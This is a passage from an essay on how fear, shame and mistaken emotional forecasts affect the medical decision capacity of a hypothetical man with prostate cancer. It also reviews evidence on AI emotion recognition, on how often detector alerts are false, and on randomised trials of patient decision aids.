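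Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen (2017), in *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment*, side with the defenders. They discuss people with severe depression who are considering deep brain stimulation, an experimental treatment in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain. They point out that fear and desperation are common in any serious illness, and that people routinely make ordinary decisions under the same influences without anyone questioning their competence. A rule that excluded desperate patients would also deny last-resort treatments to the people who most need them.

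Beeker and colleagues cite a woman of 49 whose doctors told her that ECT carried a risk of death of about one in 3,000. She agreed to it and said she hoped to be the one who died. Beeker and colleagues consider her incompetent, because consent exists to protect a person's interests and she was using it to harm herself. By contrast, they note that a patient who refuses treatment out of fear shows at least some concern for himself. Alan's fear also shows this concern, since he wants the operation because he wants to live.

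The review also found that, in one group of patients, those with more severely depressed mood were much more likely to lack capacity. In another group, psychiatric inpatients with depression had about five times the odds of regaining capacity within a month compared with those with schizophrenia and related disorders. Only 16 of these patients had depression, so the figure is imprecise, but it suggests that many emotional impairments are temporary.

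These patients differ from Alan, who is frightened, at home and newly diagnosed with cancer. Fear works faster than depression and may narrow attention differently. Still, if roughly seven in ten psychiatric inpatients with depression could make their own treatment decisions, a doctor would need strong evidence to conclude that Alan couldn't.

### Wrong predictions about future feelings

A patient can have capacity and still choose badly because he is wrong about how he will feel. Psychologists call predicting one's own future emotions affective forecasting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most people do it badly, and one reason not to make it a condition of competence is that too many people would fail.

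Smith, Smolenski and colleagues (2024), in *From Opioid Overdose to LVAD Refusals*, describe such errors among people with heart failure who refused a left ventricular assist device (LVAD), a surgically implanted pump that helps the heart. Its batteries need regular charging, and a cable passes through the skin. The researchers gave each patient a personal estimate of survival with and without the pump, then interviewed them.

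One man with a 40% chance of living two years without the pump turned it down because of the tubes, wires and batteries, saying "That's not me". Another patient said that the thought of an infection where the cable enters the body would "haunt me". A woman with a 50% chance of dying within a year ignored the numbers because she didn't want to know them, and kept returning to how healthy she felt. Smith and colleagues think the first patient probably underestimated how well he would adapt, since many people get used to the pump. They say the second patient focused on a small risk instead of a much larger one. They think these patients had capacity, but their autonomy was impaired.

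That may be true of some of them. But Smith and colleagues offer a few quotations from an ongoing trial, and the people who get used to the pump had agreed to have it. A man who says a machine is not him may be wrongly predicting how he would feel with it, or he may be saying what kind of life he is willing to lead. We can't tell which from the interviews.

Fear pushes people towards the pump as well. According to *Prevalence and Outcomes of Fears in Advanced Heart Failure*, fear of death often dominates the decision for patients who would keep the device for the rest of their lives. Anyone who worries about fear in patients who refuse the pump should worry equally about fear in those who accept it. If only refusals count as distorted, the word just means that the patient went against medical advice. Alan's case is the reverse of a fearful refusal against medical advice, because fear pushes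 him towards an operation that his doctors' guideline does not favour.

Forecasts of feelings are sometimes accurate, and their errors can go in either direction. *Divergent directions of bias* gives the example of people with kidney failure who underestimate how burdensome years of dialysis will be. In *Using emotion to guide decisions*, people making choices such as which college to apply to predicted the intensity of their feelings more accurately than their frequency or duration. Medical students who predicted intensity well were more satisfied with their hospital placements months later.

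If the same holds for cancer, Alan is probably right that a biopsy on surveillance will frighten him badly. He is more likely to be wrong about how long the fear will last, which fits the finding that anxiety falls with time after diagnosis. He could also be making the dialysis patients' mistake about surgery, failing to imagine years of leaking urine because tonight he can only think about the cancer. An adviser who corrects only the error about how long fear lasts will push him towards surveillance.

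### Shame and the questions patients don't ask

Shame can undermine a choice without impairing the patient's reasoning. *Shame, health literacy and consent* explains that people who feel ashamed tend to hide or withdraw, so they don't ask questions or admit that they haven't understood. In one study the paper cites, 40% of patients who acknowledged having low health literacy said they were ashamed of their difficulty with reading and hid it. A doctor could disclose every material risk to such a patient, get a signature and never learn that the patient hadn't followed the explanation.

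The paper lists impotence among the effects of treatment that can cause shame. Alan's options differ mainly in their effects on his bladder, bowels and erections, and shame could keep him from asking about them. If he asks only about survival, his doctor shouldn't assume that he doesn't care about these effects.

Lyons and Dolezal don't think that strong emotion shows a lack of capacity. Some of their evidence supports treating emotion as an expression of what people value. Early research on living kidney donors found that they decided at once and that none weighed the alternatives first. A parent who immediately offers a kidney to a sick child doesn't follow the textbook sequence of information, reasoning and choice, but few people would deny that the decision is the parent's own.

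### Extreme but passing emotion

In *Re T*, an English case about refusing treatment, Lord Donaldson said that confusion, shock, severe fatigue, pain or drugs could temporarily reduce a person's capacity. According to Lyons and Dolezal, however, the case law treats consent as invalid only if such factors "completely erode capacity". Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, a finding of incapacity also requires an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, and it is unclear whether fear alone could be one.

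For *Difficult Capacity Cases* (2022), Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues interviewed 26 liaison psychiatrists, who advise on mental health in general hospitals, about the capacity assessments they had found hardest. Thirteen worked in England, ten in Scotland and three in New Zealand, and they described 73 cases. One psychiatrist asked, "Is extreme anxiety, anger, distress an impairment of mind?" and thought it could be, depending on the decision.

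They disagreed about how to respond to it. Some argued that a very emotional patient can still make the decision that is right for them, and feared that doctors would slide into paternalism if they began to overrule emotional choices. Others worried about irreversible decisions, such as refusing treatment after an overdose or on learning of a spinal injury, because the patient might have chosen differently once the emotion had subsided. They also disagreed about whether psychological denial could remove capacity in a patient with no brain disease.

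Their practical methods had more in common. They put off the assessment if they could, brought in a colleague with different skills, or checked whether the decision fitted the person's values. One judged on the spot how overwhelmed the patient was and how likely they were to change their mind. When a pregnant woman had a fear of needles, some arranged psychological help early and wrote down in advance what she wanted if her life was in danger during the birth.

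In one of the cases, a man with chronic pain from an old leg injury demanded an amputation that his surgeon preferred to avoid. The psychiatrist thought that the man was driven largely by a need to win the argument, but that he had always made decisions this way, and so judged that he had capacity. The man had the operation and did very well in rehabilitation, apparently because he was determined to prove himself right. The good result doesn't prove that the assessment was correct, but the case suggests that a choice can be the patient's own even when the motive is odd.

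Kane and colleagues asked for the hardest cases, so their interviews don't show how often strong emotion causes trouble. Many of the cases were also emergencies, in which waiting could be fatal, whereas Alan has a low-risk cancer and ten days before his appointment.

### What Alan's fear calls for

Suppose Alan says he is afraid the cancer will spread while his doctors watch it. That risk is real, and an adviser who tried to soothe his fear away would lead him to underestimate the difference in spread that ProtecT found. He needs the figures, including the small difference in deaths, and an account of what surgery might do to him. He also needs to know what could reduce the risk, such as a modern scan for a more aggressive tumour that the biopsy may have missed.

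If he then chooses surgery, his fear has given him a reason, and his doctors have no more cause to question that reason than a calm man's wish to avoid incontinence. Nobody can say how much fear a 9.4% risk of spread deserves, and two men who agree on every number can still disagree about that.

Suppose instead that he thinks the tumour will kill him within a year, or that surveillance means the hospital has given up on him. His fear then rests on a false belief, which an adviser should correct before discussing the fear further. It helps to ask him afterwards to describe the options in his own words, since a frightened or embarrassed man may nod at an explanation he hasn't followed. He may then be less afraid and less drawn to surgery. Or he may still want the operation for a different reason, which his doctor should take seriously, because correcting his belief doesn't oblige him to choose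 surveillance.

Some of his beliefs will be forecasts, which nobody can show to be false in advance. If Alan says that he will never sleep again with a cancer inside him, the honest reply is that most men's anxiety eases but his might not. He could try surveillance for some months to find out. Surveillance leaves surgery open for later, with some risk that the cancer progresses in the meantime, whereas removing the prostate can't be undone.

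The case is more serious if correct information doesn't change Alan's mind. He might agree that the figures are accurate and still insist he will be dead by next summer. That resembles the fixed certainty Halpern describes, and Alan's doctor should ask whether he appreciates that the figures apply to him. A pessimist who says that someone has to be among the 3.1% is different, because he has taken in the information.

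Finally, his fear may be so strong that he can't use the information. He may ask the same question four times in ten minutes, or be unable to say what any of the three treatments involves. More figures won't help him then. An agent that notices this at two in the morning should stop explaining, tell him truthfully that he doesn't have to decide tonight, and offer to connect him with a person. It should not record that he lacks capacity, because he may be able to discuss everything clearly after some sleep.

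If he is still in this state at the appointment, the psychiatrists' methods suit him well. His urologist can postpone the decision, arrange psychological help and invite him to bring someone he trusts. A clinician should formally assess his capacity for this decision only if these steps fail, and should base the assessment on what he can do with the information.

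## How well AI systems can tell what a patient feels

An agent meant to stop explaining when Alan is overwhelmed has to notice when he is. A urologist could look at him and ask. The agent has his typed words, and has his voice, face or pulse only if the hospital gives it a microphone, camera or wristband.

### From a signal to a label

Systems that read emotions use different signals but follow similar steps. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, filmed people with a webcam at 30 frames a second and analysed the recordings with iMotions, a commercial program. In each frame, iMotions found the face and estimated 17 small movements, such as a raised brow or a widened eye. These movements come from the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue that describes facial movements but not the emotions behind them. iMotions then applied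 rules, such as counting raised inner brows towards sadness, to combine the movements into scores from 0 to 100 for seven emotions, including joy, sadness and fear.

A voice system turns a recording into numbers that describe the sound, and a neural network converts these into a rating. Some wristbands measure pulse and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating, and a trained model uses these readings to estimate a state such as stress. Schlicher, Li and colleagues (2025) review such devices in *Emotionally adaptive support*. A language model processes the words and generates an answer; for example, GPT-4o gives EmoMed a single emotion word.

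Emotion recognition systems usually produce one of two kinds of output, according to Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models*. Some name an emotion from a fixed list, often anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Others place the emotion on numerical scales, most commonly valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal or activation, from calm to excited. Fear and sadness are both unpleasant, so a system that measures only valence can't tell them apart.

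### Where the labels come from

AI systems learn to recognise emotions from recordings that people have already labelled. Often the labels come from strangers who listened to a clip or looked at a picture and said which emotion they perceived. Some researchers record actors asked to look or sound afraid. Others show participants a frightening film and label everything they record during it as fear. Wu and colleagues write that labels for body signals come either from the film or from the participants' own reports.

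People's own reports of their emotions come closest to what they feel, although people can have an emotion without noticing it or being able to name it. These reports are also scarce. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) knew of only two sets of voice recordings in which the speakers had rated their own emotions on numerical scales.

Researchers trained a voice model on podcast clips that strangers had rated for emotion, then tested it on 273 unscripted monologues whose speakers had rated their own emotions straight after talking. Agreement was scored on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. On activation (how calm or energized a speaker is), the model scored 0.48 against strangers' ratings of the monologues but 0.03 against the speakers' own. A developer who published only the 0.48 would be showing that the model rates speech roughly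 as a stranger would. The strangers' activation ratings did not agree with the speakers' either (−0.04), and their ratings of valence (how negative or positive a speaker feels) agreed only moderately (0.30).

Strangers and speakers agreed much better on the other recordings, which were of acted conversations, at 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence. But those speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings, which put them in nearly the same position as the strangers.

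Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that researchers often confuse how accurately people read a feeling from a face with how people respond to the way the face looks. A model trained on strangers' labels predicts how people respond to a face, but a hospital that buys one probably wants to know what the patient feels.

### Faces

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) tested the common belief that each of six emotions has its own characteristic facial expression, from which other people or machines can tell what someone feels. According to The Verge's *AI 'Emotion Recognition' Can't Be Trusted*, the five reviewers came from different theoretical camps and spent two years examining more than 1,000 studies.

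The supposed facial expression of fear is wide eyes and a gasping mouth. Barrett and colleagues asked whether people reliably make this face when they are afraid, whether they make it only then, and whether the pattern holds across situations and cultures. Researchers also need independent evidence that the person was afraid, which almost no study provides. Barrett and colleagues counted a match on 70% or more of occasions as strong evidence, 20% to 40% as weak, and less than 20% as no support.

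Their main figures come from a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the predicted face in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The correlation between the strength of the emotion and the strength of the expression was 0.31. In an earlier version of the analysis, fear was the only emotion whose predicted face appeared no more often than expected by chance. This matters for Alan because fear is the emotion a hospital would most want a camera to detect.

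Most studies did not count how often people make a facial expression without feeling the emotion associated with it, but some examples suggest that this is common. In one study of judo fighters who had just won, only 25 of 119 gave the eye-wrinkling smile that psychologists associate with real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the fighter felt.

People posing an emotion make the textbook face far more often than people feeling it, so software trained on posed pictures may learn a stereotype. Even trained performers vary. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, a study of photographs, found that fear, happiness and surprise were the only emotions that actors given detailed scenarios portrayed with moderate consistency.

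Barrett and colleagues found no bodily measurement that could independently show what someone felt. An angry person's skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same, and it also rises in many other emotions. So a wristband that measures skin conductance, like a camera, cannot reliably show what a patient feels.

They concluded that the meaning of facial expressions depends heavily on context, not that faces carry no information. *Context Reconsidered* gives the example of a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams at the 2008 US Open, whose expression takes on a different meaning once the viewer learns she has just beaten her sister Venus. This helps the agent somewhat if it can see Alan's biopsy result, which gives it context that a camera alone lacks.

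### The defence of facial signals

In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, a later version of their meta-analysis, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found that the full predicted face accompanied the emotion at an average rate of 0.13. The rate rose to 0.23 when they included partial expressions, and the correlation between the intensity of the emotion and that of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces.

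A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It points out that the association is as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects reported in earlier meta-analyses in the field. It also argues that Durán and Fernández-Dols left out relevant studies, such as some that measured amusement, and that including them would make the association larger.

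Both sides can be right because they are asking different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence for a psychologist studying whether feelings and facial expressions are connected. But it is poor evidence for a hospital trying to tell whether a particular patient is frightened, because the strength of people's expressions accounts for only about 9% of the variation in how strongly they say they feel.

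The same distinction applies to the largest studies on the defenders' side. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* examined people's reactions to 2,185 videos in North America, Europe and Japan. The average expression people made in response to a video predicted their average feeling very accurately, but individuals varied a lot. Averaging removes those individual differences, whereas an agent talking to Alan has only his face to judge from. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found that 21 of 28 dimensions of facial expression, including fear, distress and pain, had similar meanings across cultures. That is good evidence about how people interpret faces, but it doesn't show that the person making the face has the feeling.

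Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), in *More than just smiling*, studied real feelings rather than posed expressions. They asked 163 Dutch speakers to tell personal stories about 22 positive emotions, then to pick the few seconds in which they thought they had shown each emotion most. Nine emotions had a distinct facial pattern. Eight shared a pattern with one other emotion (raised eyebrows, for example, went with both hope and inspiration), and five had no specific pattern. That is more structure than a sceptic might expect, but the participants chose their own clearest moments, and an AI system using a camera in a clinic would also have to interpret the less clear ones.

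### Recent results against what people say they feel

Choi and colleagues showed 148 healthy Korean adults videos chosen to cause joy, anxiety or sadness, and compared scores from the program iMotions with the participants' own ratings. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* made a similar comparison with another program, FaceReader, in two groups. *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor* reports how often skin conductance measured by wearables matched the emotions people named while using a tutoring program. The table lists these results alongside those El-Tawil and colleagues got from voice and text.

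| Signal and setting | Agreement with people's own ratings |
|---|---|
| Face, Korean adults watching videos | Joy 0.43, anxiety 0.28, sadness 0.14 (not significant) |
| Face, two groups tested with FaceReader | Valence 0.46 and 0.87, arousal not significant |
| Voice, unscripted monologues | Valence 0.26, activation 0.03 |
| Transcripts of the same monologues, read by a language model | Valence 0.34, activation 0.04 |
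| Skin conductance, people using a tutoring program | Matched 41% of the time |

The studies used different statistics, so small differences between rows mean little. But estimates from cameras, microphones and language models were all more accurate for whether people felt good or bad than for how agitated they were. Agitation matters more for Alan, because measuring it would help distinguish a man in a panic, who may need to stop and sleep, from a gloomy man who can follow every figure.

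The Korean results also differed by sex. Women reported more anxiety than men and showed stronger negative expressions, but the correlation between the two measures was not significant among women (0.11, against 0.31 for men). A detector tested on a mixed group could therefore look acceptable overall and still be almost useless for the women in it.

One result from El-Tawil and colleagues favours using AI to read patients' emotions. When speakers talked about something that mattered a great deal to them, a language model's estimates of valence agreed with the speakers' own at 0.8 on the monologues and 0.7 on the acted conversations. On unimportant topics in the monologues, agreement was close to zero. Few topics matter more to a patient than his own cancer, so a model might read Alan's emotions better than it reads most people's.

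One reason for caution is that the same language model, gpt-oss-20B, decided which statements were personally significant and made the best predictions, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its decisions by hand. Another is that the result covers only valence, or whether a feeling is positive or negative, which can be obvious without software, as when a man has just been diagnosed with cancer.

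Text is still the signal from which AI systems are most likely to get better at reading emotion. The language models in this study are much weaker than the best ones now available, and a message can give information that a face can't show. When Alan types that he wants the thing out of him, a good model can work out both that he is upset and what he is upset about. But it does this mostly by understanding what he has told it, which doesn't require a theory of how people express emotions.

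### Outside the laboratory

Programs tend to perform worse in less controlled conditions. Barrett and colleagues report that programs for detecting facial movements agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, front-facing pictures. When 38 such programs were tested on more ordinary images, agreement fell below 83%. These figures measure only the detection of movements, such as a raised brow, and not the inference of emotion from them. The programs have probably improved since, but better detection doesn't establish what a movement means.

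Guessing the emotion is harder. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* gives typical success rates on spontaneous expressions of 50% to 70% for software and 15% to 65% for people. Accuracy can also vary widely between emotions. *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* cites a test in which a version of the commercial program AFFDEX recognised 91% of happy expressions, 35% of sad ones and 1% of fearful ones.

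Ordinary differences in appearance also cause scoring errors. When Choi and colleagues checked recordings with implausibly high scores, they found that iMotions had scored eyebrow shape or make-up as sadness, and naturally large eyes as fear. They excluded the affected participants from the study, but a hospital can't exclude patients for their appearance.

Noise and echoes can cut the share of emotions that voice systems correctly detect by up to 20%, according to Schlicher and colleagues. Their review also describes models trained only on healthy people that did no better than chance on recordings from a mental health data set. A small amount of further training on those recordings restored their performance, so developers can fix this problem if they have labelled recordings from the right patients. Medication can also change how people express emotion, which makes it harder to know who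 the right patients are.

Several other groups may not fit a system's training data. *Mismatching Expressions* reports that autistic people's expressions differ from non-autistic people's, looking more intense in some parts of the face and less intense in others. Expressions in Japan were often subtler than those in North America and Europe. People in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea read the wide-eyed "fear" face as a threat. Alan is 62, and studies disagree about whether facial expressions change with age. Many of those listed in *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults* found no difference, but some found weaker expressions in older people and others found stronger ones.

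Very little of this research involves patients who are learning about a treatment. *The Role of Emotions in Health Literacy and Patient Education* (Gómez-Rios, Quiroz-Martinez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 studies of patient education and found that researchers mostly measured emotions with interviews and questionnaires. Only five studies were mainly about AI. Nobody yet has good figures for how often a detector would be right about someone in Alan's position.

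### What an alert would mean

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a hospital had a much better detector than these. Out of 100 patients who use the agent, 20 are in marked distress. The detector flags 80% of the distressed patients (its sensitivity) and does not flag 80% of the others (its specificity).

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In marked distress | 16 | 4 | 20 |
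| Not in marked distress | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

Half of the 32 alerts are wrong, even though the detector is 80% accurate. Calm patients outnumber distressed ones by four to one, so a low error rate among calm patients produces as many alerts as a high detection rate among distressed ones.

The result depends heavily on how common distress is. If only 5 patients in 100 were distressed, the same detector would raise 4 correct alerts and 19 false ones. If 50 were distressed, it would raise 40 correct alerts and 10 false ones. Testing the detector on a group that was half distressed would therefore make its alerts look much more trustworthy than they would be in an ordinary clinic.

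Checking every message makes a false alert more likely. If the detector judged ten messages from a calm patient and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alert would be about 89%. Real errors would be less independent, because a patient whose writing style looks anxious once will probably look anxious again.

The harm from these errors depends on what the agent does with an alert. If it only asks the patient whether something is worrying them, 16 calm people get an unnecessary question. If it messages a nurse, the nurse makes 16 unnecessary calls and may start to ignore the alerts. If it changes its recommendation, 16 people get advice meant for someone in a different state of mind, and they may never find out why. The 4 distressed patients the detector missed could also suffer if staff assumed that no alert meant they were fine.

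Even a correct alert that Alan is afraid doesn't show whether he dreads dying or incontinence, so an agent still wouldn't know what to tell him.

### Patients who cannot report their own state

The case for using AI to read feelings is stronger when patients can't answer questions. In *Beyond the Pain Scale* (Cole, 2026), Cori Espelien, a researcher at the University of Virginia, describes software that measures small muscle movements in videos of a face and relates them to pain. She hopes it will help infants, people with dementia, and patients who can't speak because they have a breathing tube. She is still working on its accuracy and plans to test it in clinics.

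Such a tool has to meet a lower standard. Intubated patients cannot rate their pain from 0 to 10, so the alternative is a nurse's judgement from the bedside. The software could add something simply by monitoring the patient while the nurse is with someone else.

Pain is also easier to study than fear. A researcher can cause mild pain at a known moment, for example by having a volunteer put a hand in ice, and see how the volunteer's face changes. Researchers can't produce the dread of cancer this way. And a nurse who learns that a patient is in pain can look for the cause and offer relief, usually without first finding out what the patient values. Knowing that a patient is afraid is less of a guide, because the right response depends on what the patient fears. The difference isn't absolute, since pain has an emotional side and some patients accept more pain to stay alert.

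The problem with labels is worse for patients who can't speak. Developers can check a pain detector against the reports of people who can, then have to assume it works for those who can't. Schlicher and colleagues' example of models that failed on clinical recordings shows how risky that assumption is. Dementia may alter how a face moves, and a breathing tube covers part of it.

Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave babies a cookie, took it away, and interpreted the resulting scowl as anger. Years later, some of the same researchers concluded that such movements showed general distress and were not reliable signs of anger. A detector might similarly confuse pain with hunger. If the system alerts a nurse instead of giving a painkiller automatically, the nurse can check the patient and catch the error.

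This gives hospitals a reason to develop pain detection for people who can't speak, but it does little to justify reading Alan's face. He can answer questions, so software that infers his emotions would have to tell his doctors something useful that they couldn't learn by asking him.

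## What trials of decision aids show about asking patients what matters to them

Hundreds of randomised trials, most of them run before AI agents were available, have tested ways of asking patients what matters to them. The usual tool is a patient decision aid, which may be a leaflet, a video or a website. According to *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, a summary from Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, an aid states the decision, describes the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients think about which of these matter most to them. Aids are intended to supplement a conversation with a clinician, not to replace it.

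German men in Alan's position can use an online aid made for this choice, which Karschuck, Kessler and colleagues (2026) describe in *An online decision aid for patients with prostate cancer evaluating local treatment*. The urologist gives the patient a card with his PSA level, tumour grade and biopsy results, and the patient enters these online with other details about himself. He then watches videos adapted to the risk of his cancer, his life expectancy and his erectile function. At the end he gets a one-page summary to take to his next appointment.

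The patient also rates his distress from 0 to 10, and the summary includes the score so the urologist can see who may need psychological support. The doctor gets roughly the information an emotion detector is supposed to provide, from one question that the patient knowingly answers.

### A values exercise

Helping patients clarify their values can be as simple as giving them a list of pros and cons to mark. Some aids also do arithmetic. Suppose Alan rates how bad each outcome would be for him from 0 to 10, and the software multiplies each rating by the outcome's frequency per 100 men in ProtecT. The ratings are invented, and where ProtecT gave a range, the table uses the midpoint.

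| Outcome (Alan's rating) | Surveillance | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer spreads (10) | 94 | 47 | 50 |
| Daily pads for leaking urine (2) | 20 | 42 | 11 |
| No erections firm enough for intercourse (1) | 70 | 82 | 73 |
| Faecal leakage (4) | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Total (lower fits better) | 208 | 195 | 182 |

Radiotherapy fits these ratings best, although Alan asked for surgery. If he raised his rating for faecal leakage from 4 to 8, surgery would fit best. If he then raised his rating for lost erections from 1 to 3, surveillance would. The totals are too close to treat the lowest one as the answer, but the exercise leaves the weighing to Alan and could show him that his choice depends on things he hasn't thought about yet.

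The list of outcomes matters as much as the ratings. Alan said he wanted the thing out of him, but the table has no row for that. If he added "living with an untreated tumour" and rated it only 1, surveillance would gain 100 points, because every man on surveillance lives with one. In *Clarifying Values*, Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021) call this kind of exercise decision analysis and warn that a fixed list may not let patients add what matters to them. An agent that can hold a conversation might handle this better than a form.

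### What 209 trials found

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) combined 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants, from a search that ran to March 2022. The trials covered 71 decisions, and 11 trials were about treating prostate cancer. They compared aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing. The reviewers graded how certain they were of each result.

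| Outcome | Effect of decision aids (95% confidence interval) | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that match the patient's informed values | 1.75 times as many (1.44 to 2.13) | 21 | Moderate |
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 (10.6 to 13.2) | 107 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as many patients (1.61 to 2.34) | 25 | High |
| Feeling unclear about one's own values | 7.9 points lower (6.0 to 9.7) | 55 | High |
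| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many patients (0.59 to 0.88) | 21 | High |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference: 1.2 points lower (3.1 lower to 0.6 higher) | 22 | High |

Consultations took no longer when patients used the aid beforehand. When they used it with the clinician, consultations took 1.5 minutes longer, a small increase for a hospital.

The number of patients helped, according to the first result, depends on how many would have made a well-matched choice anyway. If 30 in 100 did so with usual care, about 53 would with an aid (confidence interval 43 to 64). If only 10 in 100 did, about 18 would with an aid. The figures of 30 and 10 are illustrations, and the true starting point will differ between decisions.

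Only 21 of the 209 trials contributed to this result, which is why Cochrane is only moderately confident in it. The result counts patients who were informed and also chose in line with their values. Because the trials tested whole aids, which contain both facts and questions about what matters, some of the gain may come from the facts rather than the questions.

The findings on regret are harder to explain, because one might expect fewer people to regret their choices if aids help many more of them choose what suits them. Perhaps most patients regret little whatever they choose, or regret depends more on how the treatment turns out. Regret may also take time to appear. Witteman and colleagues cite a trial in which a values exercise reduced regret, but only a year after patients had acted on the decision.

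### Effects on anxiety

Decision aids don't seem to make patients more anxious. *The Meaning of Screening*, a paper on an educational game about prenatal screening, reports that the 2024 review found no evidence that they do. There isn't much evidence that they calm patients either.

Karschuck and colleagues had already tested the German aid against a printed brochure in a randomised trial with 1,115 men. The groups did not differ significantly in anxiety, depression, knowledge, regret or any other outcome at one month or at 8 to 14 months. The team suspected they had measured too late, so they assessed 880 men immediately before and after they used the aid. Average distress fell from 6.2 to 3.1, below 5, the level at which guidelines recommend offering support.

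That is a large drop, and even short relief may be worth having for a man awake at two in the morning. However, the study had no comparison group, and only 39% of the men who used the aid gave complete answers. Men upset by the videos may have been less likely to finish. Some of the relief might also have come from doing something about the problem, and reading a brochure could have the same effect.

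*A mixed methods systematic review of cancer treatment decision-making in vulnerable populations* describes an aid that included an exercise meant to lower distress, which had no effect on anxiety. Patients in the studies the review covers said the shock of the diagnosis made deciding harder, and some wanted in-person counselling beyond the clinic visit. None of the aid trials reported providing this counselling.

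Asking patients about their values has not been shown to relieve their fear for long, and it was not designed to. A hospital that wants to help Alan with his fear will also need to do something else.

### Which ways of asking work best

Witteman and colleagues isolated the effect of the values exercise by combining trials that compared aids with an exercise to the same kind of aid without one, or with only a suggestion to think about what mattered. With the exercise, about 4 fewer people in 100 made choices that conflicted with their stated values. The exercises also slightly reduced decisional conflict, which is how unsure, uninformed or unsupported a person feels about a decision. These effects are much smaller than the Cochrane figure for whole aids, which fits the idea that facts account for much of the benefit.

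The review lists 13 methods. These are some of them, as Alan might meet them:

| Method | What Alan would do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open discussion | Talk with someone about what matters to him | Weak results overall |
| Pros and cons | Mark which advantages and disadvantages matter to him | Less decisional conflict in one experiment, but no better match with values |
| Rating scales | Rate how important each outcome is | The same |
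| Decision analysis | Rate each outcome, then see which option fits | Better match with values than other methods |
| Best–worst scaling | Pick the best and worst items from a series of short lists | Less decisional conflict among 122 men with localised prostate cancer |

Decision analysis might look best partly because of how researchers measure success. They count a choice as values-congruent if it fits the patient's own ratings, and decision analysis tells the patient which option that is. If Alan chose radiotherapy because it had the lowest total, he would count as a success, even if his ratings were careless or the list left out what he cared about most. Witteman and colleagues acknowledge this similarity between the process and the outcome, but still recommend that developers consider the method. People who tried several methods also preferred the ones that showed them how the options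 fitted their values.

Many of the trials also used healthy people. In 18 of the 43, participants imagined the decision. These 18 include the large experiments on two hypothetical operations for colon cancer, which supply much of the evidence. But at least one trial tested decision analysis with 156 men newly diagnosed with prostate cancer, and the analysis left them better prepared to decide and with less regret.

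Patients may not notice when an exercise has helped them. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, tested a method in which patients rate combinations of features and the software adapts each question to their earlier answers. Patients who used it made choices that fitted their values better, but they did not feel clearer about those values or less conflicted. An agent might also make Alan feel certain without helping him choose well. Developers who judge their agents by asking users how confident they feel could therefore misjudge whether the agents help.

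The weak results for open discussion matter most for AI agents, because they work mainly through conversation. But the trials in this group differ a lot. In one trial of 99 people with advanced gastrointestinal cancer, discussing end-of-life care improved communication but increased distress, so even well-meant questions can upset people. In another, of 894 women with heavy periods, interviews reduced the use of more invasive treatment, raised satisfaction and lowered costs, whereas information alone did not change which treatments the women had. This is good evidence that a conversation can have effects that information alone does not, at least when a trained person has time for it.

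A decision aid may also add little when counselling is already good. *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults* reports that decisional conflict fell from 57 to 10 out of 100 among patients who had counselling alone, and from 43 to 9 among those who also used the aid. The aid made no measurable difference to patients, but only 23 used it.

### The objection that information doesn't make sense by itself

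Vickers and Bennett (2024), a statistician and a family doctor, describe their article *"Sensemaking" to Aid Shared Decision Making in Clinical Practice* as a response to "information overload and decision abdication". They complain that shared decision-making often means giving patients a great deal of information without helping them make sense of it. If they are right, an agent that gave Alan the whole ProtecT table would have informed him but not helped him.

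Tinghög, Persson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Medical Homo Ignorans, Shared Decision Making, and Affective Paternalism*, agree and argue that emotion is a large part of the problem. People weigh advantages against disadvantages fairly calmly when they evaluate options, but when they have to choose, their feelings become stronger and they tend to pick the option that does best on the most emotionally striking feature. They also judge risks by how they feel about a treatment, so someone who likes the idea of an operation will tend to think it both safer and more effective than it is. A frightening outcome can produce the same fear whether its probability is high or low, which psychologists call probability neglect.

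A doctor or an agent could check for this by asking Alan whether he would still want surgery if it reduced the risk of spread from 9 in 100 to 8 instead of to 5. If his answer never changes, the numbers aren't driving his choice. That wouldn't make the choice wrong, since he may simply want the tumour gone, but his urologist would know that more figures won't help.

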